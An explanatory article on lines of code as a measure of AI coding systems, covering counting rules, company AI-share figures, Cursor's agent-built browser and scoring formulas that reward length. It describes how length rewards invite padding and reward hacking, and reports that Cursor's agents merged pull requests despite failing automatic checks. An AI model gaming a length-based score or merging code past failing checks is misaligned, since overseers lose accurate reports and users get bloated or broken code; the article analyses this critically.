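# Lines of code as a measure of AI code generation, and what to measure instead

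## Lines of code and the evaluation of AI coding systems

Lines of code (LOC) measures the size of a computer program by counting the lines in its source text. Software managers have used it since the 1960s to estimate costs and compare programmers, and programmers have objected to it for nearly as long. The measure has come back into use with AI coding systems, which are language models that write and change programs. Some suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, while others work as agents, editing files and running commands until a task is done. Such a system can produce thousands of lines in an afternoon. Counting them is one of the easiest ways to describe what it did, but the count does not show whether the code works or whether anybody needed it.

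### From source code to release

Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as Python or C, which other software turns into instructions for the machine. A large program spans many files, which a team keeps in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Some lines in those files contain an instruction, while others contain only a bracket or a comment, or are blank. A physical line is a line of text in the file, and a logical line is a single statement, however many physical lines it takes up. Splitting one long statement over four lines adds three physical lines but no logical ones, so a line count means little unless the counting rule is given.

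A change to a program goes through several stages. Its author, human or machine, edits a copy of the code and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. The author then opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections, and either reject it or merge it, which means accepting it into the shared code. Users get the change with the next release. The number of lines can differ at each stage. If an assistant writes 1,000 lines, the programmer keeps 600, and the reviewers merge 400 of those after asking for cuts, an advertisement could truthfully use any of the three figures.

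A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare systems on equal terms. In a common design, the tasks come from real repositories. The system receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood before somebody fixed it, and has to write the fix. The benchmark's makers then run tests that were hidden from the system. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes all the required tests. Each task also has a reference patch, the human-written change that originally fixed the bug, but a system can pass without reproducing it.

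### How the line count arose, and who turned against it

Early programmers punched their code onto cards, usually one line per card, so a manager could see a week's output as a stack. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) reports that by the late 1960s companies routinely measured productivity as lines per programmer per month and quality as defects per thousand lines. Early models for predicting a project's cost used the number of lines as their main measure of size.

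Lines of code were now being used to measure effort, complexity and how much a program could do. Fenton and Neil write that this was recognized as a problem in the mid-1970s, when programming languages were multiplying. A line of a high-level language may set off hundreds of processor steps, so it is not comparable with a line of assembly language, which spells out single steps. Researchers proposed replacements, including Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic number (1976), which counts the independent paths through a piece of code, and Allan Albrecht's function points (1979), which measure what a program does for its users, whatever the language.

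Both measures found users, but people kept counting lines of code. Fenton and Neil's explanation is that line counts are easy to compute and that people can picture a program of 100 lines. A better reason may be that, in their own data from two releases of a large commercial system, the complexity measures correlated closely with size, so they added less than their inventors had hoped. Line counts also predicted the number of faults in a module reasonably well, though they predicted the number of faults per line very poorly.

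Defects per thousand lines can mislead when whoever writes the code can choose its length, because adding lines lowers the rate without removing any defects. A program with 10 defects in 1,000 lines has a rate of 10. If it is padded to 2,000 lines that do the same thing, the rate falls to 5, but users still encounter the same 10 defects.

The best-known criticism of the measure came from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in his 1988 talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. Dijkstra thought that the habit of counting lines per month came from a false picture of programs as manufactured devices and programmers as the workforce that produces them. He called it a costly unit because it encourages "insipid code", and he said of lines of code that "we should not regard them as 'lines produced' but as 'lines spent'". Somebody has to read, test and repair every line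 for as long as the program is in use, so each line is a cost, to be weighed against what the program does for its users. On this view, a programmer who gets the same behaviour from half the lines has saved money.

In early 1982, the team writing the software for Apple's Lisa, a forerunner of the Macintosh, was pushing to finish within six months, and its managers began requiring every engineer to report the number of lines of code they had written on a form each Friday. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the graphics library QuickDraw, had just rewritten the part that calculates regions of the screen, using a simpler and more general algorithm. The new version ran almost six times faster and was about 2,000 lines shorter, so Atkinson wrote -2000 on the form. His colleague Andy Hertzfeld recalled that he was not sure how the managers reacted, but that they stopped asking Atkinson to fill out the form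 a couple of weeks later (reprinted in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote*, 2012).

The saving was substantial, since *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010) puts the QuickDraw version that the Computer History Museum later released at 17,101 lines in total. This is one anecdote, told by a friend, and it doesn't show how often such weeks occur. But it does show that a week of very good work can produce a negative line count and so score below a week of doing nothing.

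Entropic Thoughts' *Lines of code are useful* collects dismissals of the metric from around the internet, calls them untrue, and defends line counts as a way to measure complexity. That defence is compatible with Dijkstra, who was willing to count lines as long as they were treated as spent rather than produced. Maintaining a program of 100,000 lines is different from maintaining one of 10,000. The classic criticisms address a narrower use of the count, which is to give more credit for more lines.

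### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody rewards people or systems for raising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government uses them for control. Such regularities reflect how people behave when nothing depends on the number, and people change their behavior once something does.

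Family doctors in England, for example, were set a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, to shorten waits. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) recounts how a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign that, as a result, local health bodies in many cases would not book any appointment more than 48 hours ahead. Patients who could not book for the following week were never recorded as having waited a week. In HSJ's *PCT network lead calls on managers to take responsibility for access targets* (2005), a representative of those bodies' chief executives blamed managers for reading the target in a "simplistic" way.

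Bevan and Hood's analysis also applies to software. They point out that people who game a target may broadly share its aims; they need only a reason and an opportunity. They also list four things a reported success can mean, which someone who sees only the figure cannot tell apart: the work really improved, it improved only where it was measured and at the expense of everything else, the organisation hit the target but missed its purpose, or the organisation doctored the data.

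A programmer who is credited by the line can easily raise the count, for example by copying a block of code instead of writing one shared function, or by leaving dead code in place. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft complained in the television documentary *Triumph of the Nerds* that IBM wanted to base payment for joint work on thousands of lines of code. He asked whether Microsoft should earn less if a developer with a good idea wrote 4,000 lines instead of 20,000. Other counts of activity have the same problem. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* says that when managers track commits (saved sets of changes) or tickets (entries in a list of tasks), developers make smaller commits and split their tickets. Training that rewards longer code makes an AI system more likely to produce it, even if the system has no motive to raise the count.

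### Where line counts enter the evaluation of AI

Lines of code are most visible as a measure of AI coding systems in company announcements. In June 2023 GitHub, which hosts code repositories, advertised that users of its assistant Copilot had accepted three billion lines of code. Stephens (2023), in *Lines of Code*, found this hard to reconcile with the industry's settled view that lines are a poor measure of human developers' work, and quoted the management book *Accelerate*, which warns that rewarding developers for lines leads to bloated software. The same logic would seem to apply to machine-written code. Stephens, an analyst at RedMonk, which counts GitHub as a client, allowed that GitHub meant the number as social proof, a sign that many customers had found the tool worth using.

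The number of accepted lines is reasonable evidence that developers use a tool, but weak evidence that the tool is valuable. Third Bit notes that acceptance shows only that a suggestion looked plausible enough for the developer to press Tab, and the same developer may delete the lines an hour later. Other announcements give the share of a company's new code that AI wrote, which is usually one line count divided by another and has the problems of both.

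Line counts also appear in usage reports and on the dashboards that tool makers offer to managers, where lines suggested and lines accepted are common entries. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that, according to Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, the median developer generates about 700 lines a week with the editor and the developer at the 90th percentile closer to 9,000. The heading above these figures uses the term "power users". These developers do use the tool more, but whether they get more done is unknown. Even so, a manager who sees such figures next to employees' names has a ranking of staff, even if nobody intended one.

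A line count can't show how much of a team's additional code is useful and how much is unnecessary. Third Bit imagines a team whose lines per developer rise by 40% after it adopts AI tools, and concludes that the team has measured verbosity, meaning code longer than its function needs. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because some of the extra lines might implement features that customers wanted.

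In demonstrations of large projects, a company has a group of agents build a program such as a compiler or a web browser, and reports its length to convey the scale of the feat. Length does carry some information, because keeping a very long program consistent enough to run is hard, and a system that could write only short scripts would fail at it. But the length would be just as impressive if half the code were duplicated or never ran. A better evaluation would first establish what the program can do, and then how much of it the agents took from existing software.

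Training and evaluation can also reward length when nobody counts lines. Developers train language models partly on judgements about which of two answers is better, and evaluators often have people or a model judge (a language model used in place of tests or people) grade code. If those graders lean towards longer answers, they reward length unintentionally. However, the length they see is often response length, the number of tokens (word pieces) that a model outputs, including its reasoning and explanation. A long response can contain a very short program, so a finding about response length does not automatically hold for lines of code, or vice versa.

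Most public benchmarks score AI coding systems on something other than the number of lines they write. HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and SWE-bench, which draws its tasks from reported problems in open-source projects, are among the most cited. Both score systems by whether their code passes tests, so a high rank on either does not indicate that a system writes a lot of code. The incentive to write more comes from the announcements, dashboards, demonstrations and graders.

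### What an evaluator may really want to know

People who ask how many lines an AI system wrote usually want to know something else, probably one of four things. The first is whether the code is correct, meaning that it does what the task required, including on inputs its author did not try. Tests check this directly, but only for the cases they cover.

Maintainability is how easily people can understand, correct and extend code later. Code can pass every test on the day of its release and still be very hard to change a year later. This matters more when code is quick to produce. Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, compares coding agents to the owner of a house who kept adding rooms for 40 years. When an odd feature would have taken a week to build, a programmer dropped the idea. When it takes an hour, it is much easier to justify, and the overall design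 gradually loses its coherence.

One test of AI-generated code is whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Reviewers reject working code for many reasons, for instance because it duplicates something the project already has or solves a problem that none of the project's users have.

A merged change may still be part of a feature that never ships. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains from AI on individual coding tasks had only partly turned into released software, and they attribute the loss to the human steps in between. They also found that the number of new apps in four major app marketplaces rose moderately, while total usage did not increase.

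## Counting lines and reading the count

Two people can count the lines of the same program in good faith and one can get several times the other's total, because each has to decide what counts as a line, which files to include and at what stage to count. Measuring how much of the code an AI system wrote also requires deciding whether to credit each line to the AI or to a person.

### One function, several totals

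The function takes a list of numbers and returns the positive ones. Python has a compact notation for building one list from another, the list comprehension, and with it the function takes two lines:

```python
def positives(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if n > 0]
```

A loop does the same job in six:

```python
def positives(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
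            result.append(n)
    return result
```

An author who likes to explain things might add two comments and two blank lines, which makes ten:

```python
def positives(numbers):
    # Collect the positive numbers here.
    result = []

    for n in numbers:
        # Zero does not count as positive.
        if n > 0:
            result.append(n)

    return result
```

All three versions return the same answer for every list of numbers. The common counting rules report them like this:

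| Counting rule | Comprehension | Loop | Loop with comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical lines | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Physical lines without blanks | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Physical lines without blanks or comments | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Logical lines | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Logical lines are the safest of these because layout does not change the count. A formatter, which rearranges code into a standard style, could spread the comprehension over six physical lines and make it look as long as the loop. But a program that counts logical lines needs a parser for every language in the project, whereas any text editor can count physical lines.

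The loop is longer than the comprehension under every rule in the table. A system that tends to write loops therefore gets three times the credit for the same function.

### Comments, tests and generated files

Leaving out comments and blank lines may change a whole project's line count only modestly. In *building sqlite with a small swarm*, Kyars (2026) had a group of AI agents write a version of the database engine SQLite in the programming language Rust. It came to 18,650 lines, or about 16,155 without blanks and comments, a drop of 13%. The rule matters more when comparing two systems, because they comment in different places. In a comparison on the website of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026), the model Gemini 3.7 Flash put all 112 of its comment lines in tests and none in application code. Excluding comments would leave the length of its application code unchanged but shorten that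 of a model that puts comments there.

Tests can change a total far more. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes a browser that Anthropic's language model Claude had been writing for seven weeks. The browser itself had around 400,000 lines, its tests another 500,000, the supporting tools 130,000, and the documentation and specifications about 60,000. It would be accurate to say the project had 400,000 lines or more than a million, depending on what was counted. For the original SQLite, an extreme case, Vivian Voss puts the library at about 155,800 lines and its test code at 92,053,100, about 590 times as many.

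Tests are worth counting because they are real work and the rest of the code is less valuable without them. But test code adds no functionality for users, so a single total that combines it with other code is hard to interpret. Rašić's breakdown avoids this problem with one extra sentence.

Counting generated files is harder to justify. A tool writes these from another file, and a single command can add thousands of lines of them. One example is the list of exact library versions that many projects store alongside their code. Libraries copied into the repository raise the same problem, because nobody on the project wrote them but a program that counts every file will include them.

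### Lines added, net lines and surviving lines

Suppose an AI system writes the ten-line version of the function on Monday, and on Thursday a colleague replaces it with the comprehension. The colleague keeps the first line, which names the function, deletes the other nine, and adds one. Over the week, the two of them add 11 lines and delete 9, for a net change of 2, and one of the system's ten lines remains.

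The AI's share of the code depends on which lines are counted. The AI wrote 10 of the 11 added lines, or 91%. It wrote one of the two lines now in the file, or 50%, and that line does no computing. If the colleague had made the change during review, before the merge, a comparison of the shared code before and after the merge would show only two new lines.

Large jobs show the same spread. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents at Cursor spent more than three weeks moving the company's code from one user-interface toolkit to another. They added about 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000, for a net gain of 73,000. Such a migration is supposed to leave the product's behavior unchanged, so neither the lines added nor the net gain measures new features. Lin added that the change still needed careful review, which suggests that a count of merged lines would have been zero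 at the time.

Surviving lines are the best of these counts for judging how much a system has contributed to the code that people now have to maintain. Measuring them takes time, since nobody can know this week which lines will still be there in a year. The count is also flawed because it includes code that survives only because everyone is afraid to change it.

### Who gets the credit for a line

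Nothing in a text file shows who wrote it, so a company that wants to know has to rely on some other record, such as the AI tool's log of what it inserted or a label on each commit saying that an AI took part. Both are unreliable in ordinary use. If a programmer accepts an AI-written loop and changes `n > 0` to `n >= 0`, the line behaves differently, and the company needs a rule for deciding whose line it is. If the whole commit is labeled, the AI also gets credit for whatever the programmer typed by hand. Code that a programmer copies out of a chat window may leave no record at all.

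*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Unlike most companies, Anthropic explains its counting rule, which it gives in a footnote. It counts the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The figure understates Claude's share of the code composed by a human or an AI, because Anthropic's records have gaps and the lines not attributed to Claude include machine-generated files that no human wrote either. Anthropic's leaders have also publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that one includes scripts and experimental code.

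### How the AI share moves with what it includes

The gap between those two rules used to be much wider. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when the interviewer asked again, he said it was true on many teams, not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes the claim. It estimates that in late 2025 AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away.

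These are informed estimates, drawn partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff. An invented example shows the mechanism, though. If AI wrote half of 1,000 merged lines, adding 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts written entirely by AI raises the AI share from 50% to 90% without changing the product customers use.

If Redwood Research's estimate was about right, the share of merged lines at Anthropic written by AI rose from roughly half to more than 80% in about seven months. That is a large change, and because the counting rule stayed nearly the same, it is more informative than comparing a narrow count in one year with a broad count in the next.

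Google's figures show a similar climb. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the earlier values as 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, quotes the full description of the code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers". So Google seems to count code that has passed a human check, as Anthropic does when it counts merged lines. The phrase doesn't specify how Google credits a line that an engineer has edited, so nobody can tell from these figures whether Google's 75% is really less than Anthropic's 80%.

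The way people use the tools has also changed. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that, according to Pichai, engineers used to prompt an AI to complete their code and now supervise autonomous agents. A line that an engineer approved as a suggestion and a line that an agent wrote while the engineer was away both count as AI-generated, although they represent very different amounts of human effort.

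Meta has set a goal for the share of code written with AI. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* reports that the company expects 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit in 2026. This is a weaker condition than Google's figure. If all engineers commit equal amounts and the remaining 35% use no AI, Meta would meet the goal with AI involved in about 49% of its code. Engineers trying to meet the goal can also have AI write additional code, as well as typing less themselves.

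Even a perfect measurement of the share of code written by AI would not show how much faster people work. Redwood Research guesses that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A commenter objected that, if the 90% refers to merged code, the gain could be that small only if the code's quality had collapsed, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

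Both positions are coherent, but they differ over what the extra code is for. Suppose engineers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, so AI writes 90% of the code. If each AI line contributes a tenth as much as a human line, the total is equivalent to 190 human lines, or 1.9 times as much as before. AI lines can contribute less even when the code is good, for example if they make up a web page for viewing experiment results that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. If AI instead wrote those lines for work the engineers would otherwise have done themselves, the objector's larger gain is much more plausible.

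### Anthropic's eightfold increase

In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. The number had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code rather than only suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, as models began to work alone for longer.

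The introduction to the same document compares today's output with the whole period from 2021 to 2025, not just with 2024. Output was already rising in 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline, and the multiple could not be exactly eight in both cases. The comparison with 2024 is the better one to cite because it goes with the chart and the caveats.

Together, the share and the volume give a minimum for how much of Claude's code is additional. If the typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, the figure is now 800, and Claude wrote at least 640 of those. Claude can have taken over at most the 100 lines that engineers used to merge, so at least 540 of its lines would not have existed at the old pace. How much Anthropic has gained depends mainly on what those lines do.

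Anthropic itself warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity over quality. It also reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, in which the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate leaves out some of the code that people write only because it now takes little effort.

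The company expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than four. It notes that many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and that the research group METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The poll and the line count both suggest a gain, but the poll is too unreliable to calibrate the count. The poll also compares research staff with and without AI, while the line count compares engineers now with engineers in 2024.

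The same document reports a more concrete result that doesn't depend on a line count. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. That estimate is a guess, but users of the API would notice the drop in errors however many lines the fixes took.

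### The case for counting

The best argument for counting lines comes from Willison, who disagrees that the number is meaningless. Willison says that before coding agents, 200 lines of debugged, production-ready code was an incredibly good day for a software engineer, and 50 or 60 was more typical. If an agent lets the same engineer finish a thousand such lines a day, that is a real improvement, as long as the code is equally well tested and maintainable. Willison thinks this is possible but takes a great deal of skill and experience.

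The argument works because it counts only finished code. The time needed to write, test and debug code used to limit an engineer to far fewer than a thousand finished lines a day, so something must have changed to make that output possible.

Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing that a thousand lines are as good as the old 50. Somebody has to test them and judge whether others could maintain them, and a person who has done that already has better evidence than the line count. Equal quality also has to include doing as much useful work per line, because code can be correct, tested and pleasant to read while being three times as long as it should be or implementing a feature that nobody wanted. Willison does mention that an engineer who produces code a hundred times faster cannot keep a hundred times as much code in mind, a limit the line count doesn't reflect.

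*Lines-of-code considered helpful (or we should stop taking sick peoples temperatures)*, by the software engineer and startup founder legostormtroopr, offers a more modest defence of the count. It compares lines of code to a patient's temperature, which is quick to take and gives a nurse a reason to look further when it is high, although lowering it does not cure an infection. The essay argues that lines of code should never be a target, but that a sudden change in a team's output is a reason to ask what happened. A drop may mean that the tasks have become harder or that somebody is having a bad time at home. A jump may mean that people are merging more code without spending more time on review. The essay points out that programmers already judge other people's code this way when they look at the number of lines and the age of a new AI-written library and conclude that nobody can have checked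 it.

This advice is sound but surprisingly hard to follow. The essay compares three imaginary teams and says that the one whose line count shot up has had a massive increase in productivity. That assumes the cause from the count alone, when duplicated code would have raised it just as well. Unlike body temperature, lines per week also have no known healthy range, especially in the year a team adopts coding agents.

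Anthropic uses its own figure much as the essay recommends. The company says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to pad their code. It also claims only that the increase "indicates an acceleration", without saying how large the acceleration is. The count was flat for four years and began to rise steeply when the tools changed, which is decent evidence for that claim. Still, Anthropic sells coding agents, so it has an interest in the number being large, and its staff may use AI more than their work needs in order to learn how to get the most from it. Redwood Research mentions this extra use as one way the AI share could rise with little gain in output.

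### Lines multiplied by work per line

A simple identity separates what a line count measures from what it leaves out:

work done = lines × work per line

Total work equals the number of lines times the work per line, by definition. This is useful for comparisons. If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as before and each line represents a quarter as much work, the engineer does 8 × ¼ = 2 times as much work. If each line represents half as much, the engineer does four times as much work. At an eighth there is no gain, and below that the engineer does less work than before while appearing eight times as productive by line count.

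Anthropic's claim of an acceleration therefore requires only that work per line has not fallen to an eighth of what it was. A claim of an eightfold gain would require that work per line has not fallen at all, and there are reasons to expect that it has fallen somewhat. In John D. Cook's *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer who works mostly in Python reports that an agent commonly writes two to three times more code than necessary. If all of Anthropic's code were two to three times as long as necessary, and its 2024 code had no such excess, eight times the lines would represent 2.7 to 4 times the work. This is an illustration of scale, not an estimate, because it relies on one developer's experience, and the developer warns against generalizing from it.

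It is hard to go further because work has no agreed unit. Researchers can compare lines with something closer to the goal, such as released software, but the identity does not supply the missing factor. When two programs have to do the same job, however, the work is fixed, so the line counts directly show how much each line achieves. Cursor's experiments began much less carefully but later included such a case.

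### The Cursor browser

On January 14, 2026, Cursor published Lin's account of an experiment in which hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, "writing over 1 million lines of code across 1,000 files". A browser is a reasonable test because it is among the most complicated programs in everyday use, public standards define its required behavior, and anybody can see whether a page looks right. The announcement linked to the code and showed the browser displaying pages, but gave no build instructions or test results. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew more than six million views, according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

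Even the reported number of lines varied. R&D World reported that the agents produced 1.3 million lines in six days, and by late January another description put the browser at about 1.6 million. The difference is presumably due partly to growth in the code and partly to different ways of counting.

Two days after the announcement, the programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile the code (turn the source text into a program that can run) and got 34 errors. They then checked the latest 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly, as described in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026). The project's automatic checks had also been failing, but the agents had merged recent pull requests anyway.

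The post also suggested that the browser had never compiled. The check could not establish this. Cursor later put the agents' peak rate at roughly 1,000 commits an hour, so the last 100 commits might cover only a few minutes of work, although they may have come more slowly. But embedding-shapes was right about what mattered to a reader that day, which was that Cursor had announced a million-line browser without pointing to any version an outsider could run.

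By January 19, Cursor had added build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them within 24 hours of their being added and got a working browser window on a Mac. Google's home page looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times. Willison was impressed, and took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

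Four days later Lin demonstrated the browser in an interview, which *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) summarizes. Pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN loaded slowly but were usable. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building that part. Lin said the system allowed commits with small errors because requiring every commit to compile would have made thousands of agents wait for one another. Later commits were expected to fix the errors. The browser was a way to study how large groups of agents behave and was not meant to be a product.

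The interview also qualified the words "from scratch". The agents had chosen outside libraries for parts of the job, including one called Taffy that handles two common kinds of page layout. They copied Taffy into the repository and modified it, so anyone trying to count fairly what the agents wrote would have to decide how to treat those lines. Lin said the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts themselves, and that the instructions had never specified when they could use outside code.

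The browser worked in part, which was more than its first critics allowed. A group of agents had kept a very large body of code in good enough order to display real pages, which was new at the start of 2026. But the count of a million lines was a poor guide to what the browser could do. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, the software engineer Oliver Medhurst called it "incredibly bloated" and pointed out that Servo and Ladybird, two independent browser projects, do much more with about a million lines each.

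The critic embedding-shapes then built a rival browser in three days with a single agent. It had 20,000 lines, about one-eightieth as many as Cursor's, and used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tried it on the same blog and found everything in the right place except for one missing image. The two browsers rendered that page similarly well, which nobody could have guessed from their line counts. One blog is a weak basis for comparing browsers, though, and the longer program may well have handled sites that the shorter one could not.

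Later agents did much better. The browser that Rašić described in November 2026 has a working JavaScript engine, and Rašić uses it for everyday reading. On the BBC's site, it places all 2,745 page elements within two pixels of where Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, puts them. It has 400,000 lines of code, a quarter as many as Cursor's browser.

Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, wrote in July that Cursor's browser had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". For its next experiment, Cursor chose a task it could score. It had agents rebuild SQLite in Rust from the documentation alone, first with its old coordination system and then with a new one, and graded the results with hidden tests.

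With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, but much of this activity came from agents colliding with one another, and Cursor paused the run. The agents that planned the work didn't know each other's plans, so they had the same component built more than once, and the old system's code ended up with three separate SQL packages.

In another pair of runs, with the model Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every test. The old system wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine, and the new one wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, the old system passed 97% of the tests with 19,013 lines, and the new one passed all of them with 4,645.

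If passing the same tests counts as the same work, each line from the old system in the Fable 5 runs did less than a sixth as much work as a line from the new one. If work per line fell that steeply at Anthropic, eight times as many lines would amount to only about 1.2 times the work. Anthropic's engineers direct and review what Claude writes and should catch a third copy of the same component, so work per line probably fell much less there. Anthropic's figures most likely reflect an acceleration, but estimating its size requires some measure of the work itself.

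## How rewarding length changes the code that gets written

Anthropic says it does not reward its staff for the number of lines they write. Rewarding length can change the code a great deal, even when the reward is small and correctness is rewarded far more.

### A score that rewards lines

Suppose an evaluator scores each program like this:

score = P + λ × L / 100

P is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. L is its number of lines, and λ (lambda) is the bonus for every 100 lines. A manager who looks at test results and merged lines together is applying something like this formula, though few evaluators would write it down.

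Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct program, plus λ points for every 100 lines. A correct program of 40 lines then scores 1 + 0.4λ, and a wrong program of 240 lines scores 2.4λ. The scores are equal when λ is 0.5, and the wrong program scores higher when λ is above that.

| Program | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | P × L / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 40 lines | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
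| The same, plus 100 lines that do nothing | 1.14 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, 240 lines | 0.24 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, the correct program easily outscores the wrong one, but only because the wrong one is just 200 lines longer. A wrong program outscores a correct one when λ exceeds 100 divided by the difference in their lengths. If an agent's wrong program is 10,000 lines longer, any λ above 0.01 is enough.

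The evaluator can cap the total length bonus below 1 so that no amount of length makes up for a failed test. Padding still raises any program's score until the bonus reaches the cap, because 100 lines that do nothing add λ.

The last column of the table multiplies correctness by length instead of adding them. Wrong programs now score zero, and the highest score goes to the longest correct program, which is easiest to write by padding. Correctness can also fall. Suppose a system can write either 40 lines that pass nine times in ten or 100 lines that pass half the time. The expected scores are 0.36 and 0.5, so the system scores higher on average by writing the less reliable program.

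### Four ways a proxy fails

Lines of code are a proxy, something people measure because their actual goal is hard to measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which rewarding a proxy can break its link to the goal. They add that the four often occur together, but separating them helps because they call for different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score on a measure also selects for the noise in it. Suppose an evaluator has an agent write a feature 20 times and keeps the longest version, on the theory that longer versions handle more cases. Some versions are long because they handle more cases and others because they are wordy, and picking the longest favours both. If the two causes are independent and contribute equally to the variation in length, a version 200 lines longer than average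 will typically have only 100 lines' worth of extra substance. The longest version may still be a reasonable pick, but it is worse than its length suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to drafting basketball players on height alone, and considers it the easiest type of Goodhart to beat, since one can discount the measure for its known noise.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. When students solve an exercise, 60-line solutions may well be better than 20-line ones, because the short ones miss cases. A 5,000-line solution to the same exercise probably contains something else, such as a table of precomputed answers. *Embedded Agency* warns that this type is hard to anticipate because the relationship can change sharply. The risk is particularly relevant to coding agents because they can easily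 write far more code than the people whose work made length look like a good sign.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone increases a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so the goal doesn't improve. Large features need more code, so long pull requests tend to add more functionality. If a manager notices this and tells an agent to write at least 300 lines per pull request, the agent will do as asked, without cheating, and produce longer pull requests with the same functionality.

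Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with their own goals, such as a programmer who copies a block of code ten times to earn a bonus. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a possibly legendary episode in colonial India, in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether chasing a proxy is merely useless or does harm depends on how often the proxy and the goal are very far apart. If very large gaps are not too rare, which statisticians call a long tail, pushing the proxy higher can make the outcome worse as measured by the goal. Line counts look vulnerable to this because there is no limit to how many useless lines an agent can write, and somebody has to maintain them.

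### Targets and leaderboards at companies

The best-documented recent cases at companies involve tokens rather than lines. Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, so they can easily see how much each employee uses. In early 2026, some began to treat heavy use as a sign of a good worker. Employees who ran up their token counts called the practice "tokenmaxxing".

Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon staff used an internal tool called MeshClaw to automate unnecessary work to raise their token counts. Amazon had told employees that the counts would not affect their performance reviews, according to Roytburg's *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (2026), but several worried that managers were watching anyway. A leaderboard can evidently change behavior without any formal reward. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* attributes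 one of Amazon's leaderboards, Kirorank, to employees rather than management.

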